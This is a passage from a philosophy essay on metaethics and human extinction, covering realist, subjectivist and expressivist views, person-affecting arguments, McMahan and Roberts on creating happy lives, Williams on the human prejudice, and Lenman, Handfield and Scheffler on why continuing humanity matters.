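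Likewise, if preventing extinction is one of the things that matter most, an engineer who spends her career tracking asteroids, and does it well, hasn't wasted her life. She can be sure of this without reading all of the case for objective value in *On What Matters*.

Schroeder thinks there are facts about what matters, so he is not an anti-realist. He also thinks we can explain what these facts consist in without using normative terms. Parfit held that this view, like anti-realism, would lead to nihilism. Schroeder calls his position conservative because he is more confident that some things matter than that any such explanation succeeds. Suppose someone proposes that being bad consists in frustrating the desires of people who exist. A peaceful extinction that everyone had chosen would then not be bad. A conservative who was sure that it would be bad would look for another proposal. Schroeder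 contrasts the conservative with a "flamboyant" reductionist, who trusts the theory more and would give up the conviction instead.

The argument must assume that some things matter, and Schroeder admits that it runs into trouble on two views: global error theory, on which nothing matters, and the crude emotivism of some philosophers in the 1930s, an early form of expressivism that seems to leave no room for progress in ethics. Parfit would add reductive realism, since he denied that any fact expressible in non-normative terms could amount to something's mattering. Schroeder's argument can't refute this, because it assumes that the explanation is compatible with things mattering. But it does shift the burden of proof to Parfit, who had to show that his opponents' theories imply that nothing matters, not just that they are false.

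### The indifference pill

An example makes these positions easier to tell apart. Suppose a drug gets into the world's water supply. It doesn't harm anyone's health or intelligence, but it removes all interest in having descendants and in whether humanity continues. A virus then makes everyone infertile. A cure would be cheap, but nobody bothers to make one, and the last generation lives out its life in comfort. We are considering this future now, before anyone has taken the drug.

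| View | Would this extinction be bad? | Are the people who took the drug mistaken not to mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivist | Yes, if we who judge it disapprove | No |
| Idealising subjectivist | Yes, if we would disapprove on reflection | Only if reflection would restore their concern |
| Rigidifying subjectivist | Yes, if our actual present attitudes condemn it | By our standard, but not by theirs |
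| Expressivist | Yes, said in disapproval | Yes, again said in disapproval |
| Error theorist | No, and it would not be good either | No, since there is no badness to miss |
| Realist | Yes, if there is such a fact | Yes, if there is such a fact |

According to simple subjectivism, we speak the truth when we call this extinction bad, and so do the drugged people when they say it isn't, because each group is describing its own attitudes. A cruder subjectivist might say that an outcome's badness depends on how the people living through it feel. The drug would then remove the badness, and putting it in the water would be as good a response to the virus as a cure. This is hard to believe, and few subjectivists would want to defend it.

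Idealising subjectivists have to decide where reflection starts. If the drugged people would begin to care again after learning the history of their species and of the drug, then their indifference is a mistake by their own standards. But they might learn all of this, understand exactly what the drug did to them, and still not care. A subjectivist could insist that reflection must start from the attitudes they had before the drug, but would need a reason, since education and falling in love also change what people care about and no one proposes to undo those changes. Saying that the drug made their attitudes worse would assume that the earlier attitudes are the right standard.

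Rigidification is meant to avoid this by tying the word "bad" to the attitudes we actually have now. If we define a metre as the length of a certain rod today, a metre will not get shorter when the rod shrinks. Likewise, if "bad" means what our actual present attitudes condemn, no drug can make extinction stop being bad. But the drugged people can tie their own word to their own attitudes in the same way. Their word would sound and work like ours but not apply to extinction, which would bring back the twin properties that Clarke-Doane described.

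There is a further problem, which appears if we reverse the example. Imagine discovering that our own concern for humanity's survival comes from a drug in our great-grandparents' water. If our present attitudes fix what "bad" means, the discovery shouldn't trouble us at all. For most people it would. (Street's account of evolution is not so different from this story, except that natural selection took the place of the drug.)

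The expressivist's answer probably comes closest to what people ordinarily want to say. We can condemn the extinction, the indifference that allowed it and the drug that caused the indifference, without first checking what anyone in that future feels. But each of these judgements expresses our own attitudes, and an expressivist who had taken the drug would use the same theory to explain why extinction is nothing to worry about.

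A realist can say that the drug stopped people from recognising a fact about value, but that doesn't follow from realism alone. If our extinction would in fact be better, the drug corrected a mistake. To say which happened, the realist needs the premises about population and the future from the previous section.

The drug would also create conflict between people living at different times. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's point about one version of Parfit's Tuesday case, in which the man's preferences change at the stroke of midnight. His earlier selves would plot to make his Tuesday self suffer. Similarly, if we knew that the drug was coming, we would have good reason to build a machine that released the cure automatically. The people who came after the drug would have no reason to maintain the machine, and would have a reason to switch it off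 if it needed expensive repairs. If reasons depend on each person's own attitudes, neither side would be making a mistake.

### Does giving up objective value weaken the will to survive?

Apart from what these theories imply, there is the question of how believing them affects people. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie thought philosophy itself could be dangerous. In *The end of the world*, Leslie (1996) surveyed threats to humanity ranging from disease to high-energy physics, and complained that philosophers as well as politicians were ignoring the dangers to future generations. He also thought relativism and emotivism weaken the will to survive. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) put philosophers who see no duty to keep humanity going on the same list as nuclear war and new diseases.

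That list mixes relativists with people who deny that we have a duty to keep humanity going. Someone who denies that duty can still be a thorough realist. He may believe, for instance, that we have an objective duty to people who exist but none to create new ones. If his arguments make people careless about survival, that isn't an effect of relativism.

Kahane gives the best argument that metaethics can be dangerous, although he is writing about belief in nihilism. He observes that what we care about tends to depend on what we think is worth caring about. Someone who valued bird-watching but comes to see it as completely pointless will usually lose interest in it. A convinced nihilist thinks everything is pointless, so we should expect many of their concerns to fade. Kahane thinks our aversion to pain, hunger and cold would probably survive, because it doesn't depend on sophisticated beliefs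 about value. Moral ideals and long-term projects would be much less secure. Concern for people who will live in a thousand years seems to be among the more fragile, since hardly anyone has it by instinct.

Kahane admits that this is partly an empirical question, and the effect may be limited. People may value some things because they already care about them. A father doesn't usually love his daughter because he has concluded that she is valuable, and if he became a nihilist he might still love her and want there to be a world for her children. This is compatible with Kahane's claim, which covers many of our concerns but not all of them. Still, concerns like the father's might be enough for a nihilist to care about what happens in the next century.

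The argument also doesn't easily extend to relativists and emotivists, because they don't think all their evaluative beliefs are false. An emotivist who is horrified by extinction has no reason, on her own theory, to be less horrified. Leslie's worry would then apply mainly to people who hear that value depends on our attitudes and conclude that nothing matters, as Hare's guest might have done. Mackie thought that losing belief in objective values could make people care less, at least for a time. Hare's story suggests otherwise, but it is about one young man, and Hare had his own theory to defend.

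Better evidence would have to establish the direction of causation. Kahane distinguishes feeling that nothing matters because one is depressed from feeling depressed because one believes that nothing matters. Similarly, a survey might find that relativists care less than other people about human survival, but people who care less may simply be more willing to become relativists. A better test would be whether people's support for, say, asteroid defence changes after a course in metaethics, compared with similar people who took a different course. Without such evidence, Leslie's claim is a plausible guess about people who mistake anti-realism for nihilism, and a much weaker one about everyone else.

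### What anti-realists keep and what they lose

Consider a woman who would be pleased if humanity died out painlessly over the next century. She has her facts right, her attitudes are consistent, and years of reflection have not changed her mind. She would be pleased because she prefers a quiet planet, not because she hates anyone.

Anti-realists who care about survival can oppose her as firmly as anyone else, without needing her agreement or a proof that she is confused. They can vote against her, fund the asteroid telescopes she would close, and stop her by force if she starts to spread an infertility virus. They can also argue with her, by looking for a fact she has missed or for one of her values that conflicts with the others.

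They lose a ground for saying that she is mistaken. On Street's view, if nothing in the woman's attitudes commits her to wanting humanity to continue, she is not overlooking any reason to want it. An idealising subjectivist has to say the same, because the woman has already done the reflecting. An expressivist can sincerely call her mistaken, but doing so gives no ground for his opposition. An error theorist can tell her that extinction would not be good, but must also tell her opponents that survival would not be good.

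A realist can say that the woman is wrong, and would be wrong even if everyone agreed with her. It is less clear how much this would help in an argument. Parfit had no proof to offer even the man who was indifferent to future Tuesdays. If the woman says the loss of future generations doesn't strike her as bad, the realist can repeat that it is bad but has no further evidence to show her.

The two sides differ more in how they can regard their own views. A realist has to allow that the woman may be right, and that his own attachment to humanity may be a mistake that no amount of reflection would reveal. A subjectivist who still wants humanity to survive after reflecting as fully as possible doesn't have to worry about that kind of mistake.

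## Can an outcome be bad when no one is left to judge it?

Neither the woman who would welcome a quiet planet nor her opponents would be there to judge it. The American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, his book about nuclear war, observed that extinction removes everyone who could regard it as a loss. He imagined a substance that sterilises every human being and does no other harm. It would shorten no one's life, yet the species would die out. The people sterilised would not suffer the loss, since they would be dead by then, and the unborn could not mourn it, since they would never have existed.

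Schell thought that our usual ways of judging fail when no one is left to judge. We measure things by their usefulness, justice, beauty or goodness, and these standards all presuppose that there are people. They are the only standards we have, and extinction would end their use, leaving "the impossibility of a judgment without a judge to pass it". If we imagine a god or an alien looking down on the dead planet and measuring the loss, he wrote, "we have covertly manufactured a survivor".

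### Judging the end from before it

We can judge human extinction before it happens, by standards that are still in use, even though no human being could ever correctly think "humanity is now extinct". Schell took this as a sign of how hard extinction is to grasp, but the same is true of many ordinary facts. For example, nobody on a ship can correctly say "everyone aboard is asleep", but the captain can say at dinner that everyone will be asleep by three and that this will be dangerous.

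An outcome is a complete history. A history in which humanity dies out in 2100 has many judges before that date, including Schell and us, and none after it. Someone who thinks it worse than a history in which humanity lasts another million years is comparing the two as wholes. They can make this comparison even if no one is alive at the end of the shorter history, just as a reader can think a novel ends too soon even if all the characters die on the last page.

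Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, recommends judging extinction from the perspective of an impartial non-human observer who is interested in welfare. Schell would have called this observer a manufactured survivor, and an evasion. But the observer doesn't have to exist in the outcome or anywhere else. He is a way of specifying which things count, and anyone can make the same calculation without him. Schell's suspicion is fairer when applied to people who feel sad about the empty Earth because they picture themselves walking through it. He quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who made a similar complaint about people who fear death and imagine themselves standing over their own corpses.

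Schell himself answered that the living experience extinction now, as a shadow over their lives. This is true of people who know about the danger and mind it, but it covers only their dread and leaves out the extinction itself. If a burst of radiation from space killed everyone without warning, no one would have dreaded it, yet few of us would think the extinction any less of a loss. Schell wouldn't have either, since he thought that cancelling all future generations was in a sense an even greater loss than the untimely death of everyone alive.

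He also denied that we can say, in any simple sense, that the end of the world is bad, because mankind is the source of both good and evil. But we can judge a source by what it produces. If mankind produces more good than evil, we have reason to regret its end. This assumes that the good and evil in human lives can be added up, and that they remain good and evil when the people who judge them are gone.

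### Moore's two worlds and the last man

Sidgwick thought that nothing is good except in relation to some consciousness or feeling. He accepted that beauty is objective in the sense that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, but he did not take this to mean that beauty could exist apart from any mind. He wrote that no one would think it rational to make nature beautiful if nobody could ever contemplate it.

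G. E. Moore replied that he did think it rational. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks us to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One is as beautiful as we can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in the most exquisite proportions, and the other is simply a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more useful. He agreed that it would be better still with people there to enjoy it, but he needed only the claim that its beauty adds some value by itself.

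Comparing the two worlds is difficult because we have to picture them, and picturing a mountain is rather like looking at one. The filth disgusts us even though nobody in that world is there to be disgusted. We can try to correct for this and still prefer the beautiful world, though probably with less confidence. Moore himself changed his mind, and by the time he wrote *Ethics* (1912) he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

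This dispute matters less than one might expect, because we can compare two outcomes as long as one of them has value. If Sidgwick was right that a world without any consciousness has no value at all, then its value is zero, which is worse than a flourishing future and better than a hellish one. His view makes the end of all conscious life a greater loss than Moore's does, because nothing of value would remain. On Moore's view, the forests that grew over the cities would be worth something, and if people would otherwise have spoiled more beauty than they made, that would count in favour of human extinction.

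In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described a last man who has survived the collapse of civilisation and spends his remaining days destroying every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly. He harms no other person, and nobody will ever miss what he destroyed. Many people believe that we may do as we please so long as we don't harm others or irreparably harm ourselves. By that principle, the last man does nothing wrong. Routley thought he plainly does, and that we need an ethic that isn't only about people.

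We might dislike this outcome because the man is a vandal, or because the animals lose the rest of their lives. To find out whether the plants matter in themselves, we can change the case to remove both objections. The last man dies peacefully, the last animal dies after him, and then lightning burns down the last forest. Anyone who thinks the fire makes the history of the world worse agrees with the younger Moore. People who were shocked only by the man's behaviour can say that the fire doesn't matter.

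The American environmental philosophers J. Baird Callicott and Holmes Rolston disagreed about where the value of such a forest would come from. Callicott thought that all value comes from valuers, but that they can value things besides themselves and their own experiences. A father values his newborn daughter for her own sake, even though he is the one doing the valuing. In the same way, we can value a forest that will still be standing when we are gone. Rolston objected that this leaves nature without value until someone arrives to value it. He argued that a tree heals its wounds and resists parasites, and that things went well or badly for trees long before anyone cared.

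Rolston is right that things can go well for a tree, but it doesn't follow that this is good, since things can also go well for the smallpox virus. In any case, Rolston and Callicott can both condemn the last man. They would have to disagree about a planet of trees that no valuer ever thinks about, because Rolston can find value there and Callicott can find at most the potential for it. We are already thinking about the Earth after our extinction, so it is not such a planet.

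### Bad, but for whom?

A different objection grants that we can judge an empty world from here, and asks whom its emptiness is bad for. Take Schell's sterilising substance again, and suppose that the last generation doesn't mind. The person-affecting argument then runs as follows:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. An outcome is worse for someone only if he or she would have been better off in the other one.
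3. Nobody can be better or worse off in one outcome than in another in which he or she never exists.
4. The people whose births extinction prevents never exist if it happens, so it is not worse for them.
5. If the extinction is peaceful and welcome, it is not worse for anyone who does exist.
6. So a peaceful and welcome extinction is not worse than survival.

Premise 5 restricts the argument to unusual cases, and the argument does not support nuclear war. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. She argues that a contractualist can object to extinction because of the pain, death or psychological trauma it causes to existing people, but not because it would prevent millions of births or end civilisation and rational life.

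The argument resembles one that the Greek philosopher Epicurus made about death. He held that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. The usual reply is that death is bad for a woman who dies at thirty because she would otherwise have had fifty more good years. On this view, she doesn't have to feel the loss. It is enough that she exists in both possible histories and has less in one of them. This reply doesn't work against the argument about extinction, because a person who is never born exists in only one of the two histories, so there is no shorter life to compare with the longer one. One could therefore reject Epicurus's argument about death and still accept a similar argument about extinction.

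Many philosophers respond by rejecting premise 1. Da Silva agrees that potential people lose nothing by never existing, but he thinks the history of the world can be worse for lacking the good lives they would have had. This loss is impersonal, meaning it makes the outcome worse without being worse for anybody.

Some philosophers doubt that "worse" makes sense when used this way. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works like "big". A red book is red and is a book, but a big flea is not a big thing that happens to be a flea, and a good burglar is not a good thing that happens to be a burglar. We need the noun to set the standard, and Geach thought that "thing" and "event" are too empty to do so. On his view, asking whether extinction would be a bad thing to happen is like asking whether it would be a big one without saying what kind of thing it would be big for.

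Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the idea that nothing is good absolutely, only good in some way, such as good for someone, good at something, or good to eat. In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), Richard Kraut adds that we have no use for absolute goodness. Once we know that a holiday would be good for a tired nurse, we have a reason to want her to have it, and saying that it would also be good absolutely doesn't give us another.

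If they are right, premise 1 looks much more plausible, since a loss that is bad for nobody seems not to be bad at all. Yet Da Silva reports that Kraut still calls the end of humanity the greatest of all catastrophes, partly because humans can experience and produce more good than any other species, and that he counts future humans among those who lose. Da Silva also notes that Kraut occasionally writes as if extinction could harm future generations. It is hard to see how he could avoid this, because if every loss has to be somebody's, people who are never born must be able to lose something, which premise 3 denies.

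Instead of calling extinction bad, period, we can also say that everyone has a reason to want it not to happen. This keeps the judgement but avoids the disputed word "bad", so Geach's point about fleas doesn't apply. But someone who accepts premise 1 will ask what the reason could be if extinction hurts nobody, so we still need an argument about which outcomes we have reason to prefer.

### The reply from miserable lives

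Suppose a child's life would contain only intense suffering, which neither suicide nor euthanasia could end. She wouldn't be better off if she never existed, because there would be no such person. Premises 1 to 3 therefore imply that her existence doesn't make an outcome worse. McMahan (2024) discusses a similar case in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* and finds this impossible to believe. He thinks we have a reason not to create such a child because her life would be bad for her, even though it would not be worse for her than never existing.

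The "worse for someone" test therefore seems too narrow, but it is easy to repair. We can say that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone or contains a life that is bad for the person who lives it. The miserable child's life can now make an outcome worse, but a peaceful extinction still doesn't count as worse than survival, since it contains no bad lives that survival would have prevented. The example of the child therefore refutes the original argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

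To go further, we would have to show that good lives count in favour of an outcome much as bad lives count against it. But most people think we have a reason not to create miserable lives and no reason to create happy ones, a view philosophers call the Asymmetry. In *A Response to McMahan*, Christopher Belshaw (2024) uses a similar contrast to argue that we shouldn't start any lives, because the bad parts of a life give us reasons not to start it and the good parts give us no reasons to start it.

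McMahan's counterexample involves a couple who want a child. The woman has a condition that will leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell, and so with less enjoyment of food. If she takes a medicine for six weeks first, she will conceive a different child with a normal sense of smell. The couple are too impatient to wait. Most of us think they should have waited, but this is hard to explain if undesired future pleasures give no reason to create anyone. McMahan thinks if there is a reason to create a happier person instead of a less happy one, there must also be a reason to create a happy person instead of no one.

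This last step is open to doubt. Parfit's principle for cases where the same number of people live either way already implies that the couple should wait, but it doesn't apply to adding people. McMahan admits that many more people accept the reason to choose the better-off child than the reason to have a child at all, but he can't see how producing a lesser good could be worse than producing no good.

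McMahan thinks creating happiness is less important than preventing misery. He ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest: to avoid harming someone who exists anyway, to avoid creating suffering by creating the sufferer, to benefit someone who exists anyway, and to create happiness by creating someone to enjoy it. The first two are about equally strong. If we set aside the people alive when extinction happens, the only benefits it prevents are of the weakest kind.

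If these weights carry over from reasons to outcomes, McMahan's view gives suffering its full weight but puts *w*, the weight of happiness lost because nobody is born to enjoy it, between zero and one. Take a life with six units of happiness and five of suffering, which is barely worth living. If *w* is a half, that life contributes three minus five, or minus two. A future full of such lives would then be worse than extinction, even though each was worth living. McMahan recognises a similar problem, that on his view it may be worse to create enough people whose lives are worth living than to create one person whose life is not. He thinks he may be able to avoid this, but calls the problems with his view serious.

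### McMahan and Roberts on the extinction intuition

McMahan (2025), in the University of Illinois lecture *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, uses the same idea to explain why extinction would be so bad. Extinction would frustrate many interests of the people alive at the time, and perhaps of people in the past. But if it would be as bad as many of us think, the main reason must be that a vast number of very good lives would never be lived.

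The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that extinction is a poor test of whether creating happy lives is valuable, because our reaction to it may come from something else, such as existing people's thwarted preferences. A better test would be a case in which existing people lose nothing. Jonathan Glover imagined one in which a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile.

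*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Melinda Roberts, 2025), a draft for a conference in Oxford that June, examines McMahan's view of this pill. In Roberts's version, each existing person has a welfare of 8 without the pill and 10 with it. If the pill is not taken, a great many future people will also exist, each with a welfare of 10. McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes the outcome worse. Since everyone alive gains from it, the explanation of why it is worse has to mention the people who would have had good lives.

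If we treat Roberts's numbers as amounts, eight billion people would gain 16 billion units from the pill. On the total view, losing 1.6 billion future lives, about twelve years of births at today's rate, would cancel that gain. Da Silva stresses that if extinction is bad only because of lost welfare, a large enough benefit to the present generation could make up for it, even when the alternative is a very long and good future. The benefit would have to be enormous if that future lasted a billion years.

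Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, whether or not they turn out to exist, and that a good life benefits the person who gets it. Unlike McMahan, she even thinks that such a life is better for the person than never existing, so she rejects premise 3. But she doesn't think that any of this makes extinction bad. To reach that conclusion, McMahan also needs to claim that the losses of people who never exist count against an outcome in roughly the same way as other losses.

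Roberts's alternative is the "loss distinction thesis", which holds that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some time. If a child is born to a life of misery, her loss counts because she exists in the outcome where it occurs. If a child who would have been happy is never born, she matters just as much, but her loss doesn't count because she never exists in that outcome. Roberts thinks that, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, as long as no available alternative is better still for the people who would exist only if humanity survived. Some philosophers go further than Roberts and let the ranking of outcomes depend on who comes to exist.

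Roberts supports the thesis with an example. Suppose you are holding a kitten and leave it to a miserable life. Roberts doesn't think you could make up for this by arranging for twenty happy kittens to be born, and most readers will probably agree. But most of us would also refuse to let one kitten suffer to give treats to twenty others that already exist. The example may show only that it is wrong to neglect one kitten to benefit others, whether or not the others already exist.

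Another of McMahan's arguments concerns a distant planet that we could populate. Most people there would have good lives, but it is statistically certain that some would have miserable ones. Suppose that, out of every hundred, ninety would have a welfare of 10 and ten would have −10. The total is 800. If only the misery counts, the total is −100, and it seems that we would have to leave the planet empty. Roberts agrees that this is hard to accept, and she thinks it is permissible to populate the planet. She considers each possible person separately, so no one's happiness has to make up for anyone else's misery. Each has a nine in ten chance of a good life, which makes an expected welfare of 8, and we often think it permissible to take a gamble like that on behalf of our own children.

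This seems to depend on our not knowing who will be miserable. Suppose that the colonists travel as frozen embryos, that a test has shown which ten in every hundred will have miserable lives, and that we can't remove them from the ship. The numbers are the same as before, but those ten no longer have a gamble worth taking. Anyone who still thinks we may launch the ship must be counting the happiness of the other ninety as a reason to launch it.

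Roberts also distinguishes between what we may do and which outcome is better. She thinks that we may populate the planet, but that if some of the people there are miserable, the outcome is worse than if nobody had ever lived there. If we rank human futures in the same way, a peaceful extinction that leaves existing people no worse off would be better than any future with some miserable lives in it, however many happy ones there were. We would be allowed to choose survival even though it was the worse outcome. This is hard to accept for someone who began by thinking that extinction was neutral.

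McMahan's position is uncomfortable too, since his paper ends, according to Roberts, with a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, then the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The number of lives at stake may resolve this, since a reason too weak to oblige one couple to have a third child could still be very strong when billions of lives depend on it. But then every couple could decline to have children without doing anything wrong, and together they would cause extinction, which McMahan thinks may be the worst thing that could realistically happen. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) argues that moral philosophy has yet to give a promising explanation of what would be wrong with such an extinction.

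## Does extinction matter only from a human point of view?

McMahan and Roberts disagree about extinction, but both rank whole histories without favouring anyone who lives in them. Some philosophers doubt that such an impartial standpoint exists. Others think it does, but that our extinction matters much less from that standpoint than from a human one.

### The universe's point of view and the view from nowhere

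In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick wrote that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The phrase describes the impartial standpoint behind his principle of universal benevolence. He also thought that when people live doesn't affect how much their happiness matters, so happiness in the year 3000 counts for as much as happiness today.

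Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) describes how a person might reach such a standpoint. We step back from our ordinary view and form a new one that includes us, and our ordinary view, as part of the world. We can repeat this, relying less each time on what is peculiar to us. Nagel thought that only some reasons survive this process. A woman with a severe headache can look at it from outside and still see a reason for it to stop, and anyone else has that reason too. A man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but the rest of us needn't see any reason to want him to reach the top.

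The wish for humanity to continue could be like the wish to be rid of a headache, which gives anyone a reason to help, or like the wish to climb a mountain, which gives a reason only to the person who has it. In the second case, extinction would thwart something we have reason to want, but an outsider who understood us perfectly could still be indifferent to it.

### Williams on the human prejudice

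In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) denied that there is a cosmic point of view. He thought that people who feel crushed by the size of the universe confuse the idea that human activities fail a test of cosmic importance with the idea that no such test exists. If there is no test, we can't have failed it. The only standpoint left is ours, and human beings are important to us, as we would expect.

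Critics call this preference for humans a prejudice, like racism. Williams replies that racists who had to defend themselves gave further reasons, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, and that those reasons were false. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without needing any reason beyond their being human. If someone says we should care about self-awareness or rationality instead, Williams asks why. One possible answer is that the world is simply better if it contains self-aware beings, but that answer relies on the cosmic standpoint again.

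Utilitarians such as Singer appeal to suffering instead, and often imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams thinks this would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who got an adequate idea of it, and acted on it, would annihilate the planet if they could. From this impartial standpoint, extinction seems good because it ends suffering. But Williams deliberately chose the simplest version of the observer, who takes on only suffering. This amounts to giving zero weight (*w* = 0) to happiness that is lost because nobody is born to enjoy it. An observer who also took on every pleasure might want the planet to carry on.

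Williams also thought that we can't care equally about all suffering, and that we need this limit to stay sane and shouldn't treat it as a bias to correct. A utilitarian can accept much of this, because we can compare amounts of suffering without feeling all of it, as a health minister does when comparing two vaccines.

Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, raised another objection, this one to Sidgwick. He argued that taking the universe's standpoint requires people to detach themselves from the loyalties and affections that make them who they are, and then to ask whether theory can justify having them. A grandmother who wants her family to continue would have to regard that wish as a means to general happiness, which is not how she experiences it.

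Williams's *The Human Prejudice* ends with a story about aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and well informed about our history. They conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until we are removed. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, but we never need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

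Williams compares this loyalty to Basque separatists' attachment to their people. Such loyalty usually extends to the group's future. Someone devoted to Basque culture wants the language to have speakers in two hundred years, not just for its present speakers to be treated well. His view can therefore explain why even a peaceful extinction would be a loss to us. But it gives a reason only to people who have the loyalty, and the woman who would welcome a quiet planet can answer his question by saying she is on the other side.

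Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that Williams has confused the source of value with the scope of a judgement. Taking the cosmic standpoint means asking how much something matters when we consider everything, so Kahane calls it a view of everywhere rather than a view from nowhere. That question doesn't presuppose values independent of us. An anti-realist about value can still ask how important humanity is, all things considered, just as an anti-realist about numbers can still calculate the age of the universe. This seems right, since even an expressivist can care impartially about everyone.

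### Lenman on why the date doesn't matter

Suppose, then, that we can judge extinction impersonally. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from this standpoint it doesn't matter when it happens. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will die out at some time, whatever we do.
2. Whenever that happens, some generation will be the last, and will see its projects cut short.
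3. Postponing extinction moves this misfortune to other people but doesn't prevent it.
4. Human history has no plot or goal that would make an early end tragic in the way that an early death is.
5. So, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter when we die out.
6. But we want people to come after us, think about us and carry on what we care about, much as many of us want children.
7. So we have good reason to want extinction not to come soon, and this reason comes from our own place in history.

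In the fourth step, Lenman answers the claim that humanity is still young. He says that today will seem to have been the childhood of the species if human beings last for many thousands of years, and its old age if we disappear tomorrow. A child who dies at six misses adulthood, but there is no stage of life that a species ought to reach. Lenman also thinks that the wish for successors gives way if they would suffer badly, just as a couple's wish for a baby should give way if the child's prospects were terrible.

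On the total view, the fifth step is false. Suppose that every generation has welfare *g*, except the last, which has *g* − *C*. A history with *n* generations then contains *ng* − *C*. Lenman is right that the loss of *C* occurs exactly once, whatever *n* is. But each extra generation adds *g*, so a later extinction is better if lives are worth living. It is also better if we care about average welfare per generation, which is *g* − *C*/*n* and rises slightly as *n* increases.

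Even a person-affecting view doesn't clearly support Lenman. In *A good exit*, Handfield points out that if we postpone extinction by a generation, the people who would have been last are better off. The new last generation bears the misfortune of being last, but it is not worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed. Every postponement therefore helps someone and makes nobody worse off.

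Lenman's conclusion requires either a theory of value that adds up the misfortunes in each history and ignores the good lives, or the claim that our thwarted projects, like the unclimbed mountain, don't matter impersonally. Handfield thinks they do matter, since an impartial observer with even a little benevolence would want our projects to succeed. Still, Lenman may be right that the date of extinction has no importance of its own. Handfield compares a dense population the size of New York's that soon dies out with one the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. Both histories contain the same number of lives, and each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. He sees no reason to prefer either history, and a total utilitarian would agree.

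### Where Handfield puts the badness

Handfield accepts much of Lenman's view. He thinks the main reasons against extinction come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and he shows how these reasons can conflict with impartial ones. In his model, a generation's well-being is the sum of its private goods, such as health and pleasure, and its shared goods, which it gets when later generations continue its projects.

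Suppose our private goods are worth 50, and having successors would give us shared goods worth another 20. Conditions on Earth have become so harsh that the next generation, which would be the last, would have a well-being of −30. If we have children, we get 70 and they get −30, for a total of 40. If we don't, the total is 50. Having children would therefore make us better off by 20, but the overall outcome would be worse.

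Handfield thinks our descendants will almost certainly face this choice if the species lasts long enough. The Earth will become too hot to live on millions of years before the sun swells into a red giant, in about five billion years. People who escape to other stars will eventually run out of usable energy. At some point all future lives will be wretched, and impartial reasons will favour an earlier end even if the last people desperately want successors. This is no reason to choose extinction now, because many good centuries might follow a few bad ones.

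### Scheffler's two cases

Lenman compares the wish for successors to the wish for children. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks much more depends on it. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012), he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after we die. In one of his two main cases, you will live out a normal life, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In the other, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, the human race has become infertile, much as in Schell's example of the sterilising substance. The infertility case is the cleaner test, because we can't explain our reaction to it by the early deaths of people we love.

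According to *After the Meteor Strike*, a review in the London Review of Books, Scheffler predicts that we would react to either case with what he calls, by way of understatement, "profound dismay". Many of our activities would come to seem pointless, most plausibly political reform and medical research that will take decades. Scheffler suggests that the loss might extend to art, music and history, and possibly even to food, drink and sex. Most of us manage to live with the knowledge that we will die, so if he is right, the existence of strangers in the future matters more to us, in a sense, than our own survival.

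Commenting on Scheffler's lectures, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt both doubted that the prospect of extinction would undermine as many activities as he claimed. Frankfurt argued that we could go on caring about comfort, pleasure and whatever else we value for its own sake. Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, had already argued that the significance of what we do doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Scheffler's claim seems secure for activities whose point lies in the future, such as searching for a cancer cure that would arrive too late to help anyone. It is weaker for pleasures such as a good dinner. If people in James's novel lose their appetite for dinner too, that may be more because they are depressed than because dinner has lost its value.

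The dismay, like the dread Schell described, depends on people knowing what is coming. But Handfield reads Scheffler as concerned with whether we really have a future. On that reading, the cancer researcher would lose something if humanity had no future, even if she never found out.

Scheffler's view also risks implying that no generation's projects have value. Everyone who has thought about it knows that humanity will end. If each generation's projects had value only because the next generation's did, the last generation's projects would have none, and so neither would those of any earlier generation. Handfield notes that some of Scheffler's remarks suggest we would need infinitely many successors, but he thinks the view can do without this. Our projects may only need to continue for a long time after our deaths. If people gave up philosophy next year, that would be a greater blow to a philosopher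 working today than to Plato, whose projects have already continued for more than two thousand years.

### Cholbi's impersonal hope

Scheffler thinks our reaction to these cases suggests that we care about more than experiences, that we don't judge extinction by adding up gains and losses, and that valuing something partly means wanting to preserve it. He thinks it also suggests that we want a personal relation to the future, so that dying is "more like a party one had to leave early" than like leaving a room of strangers.

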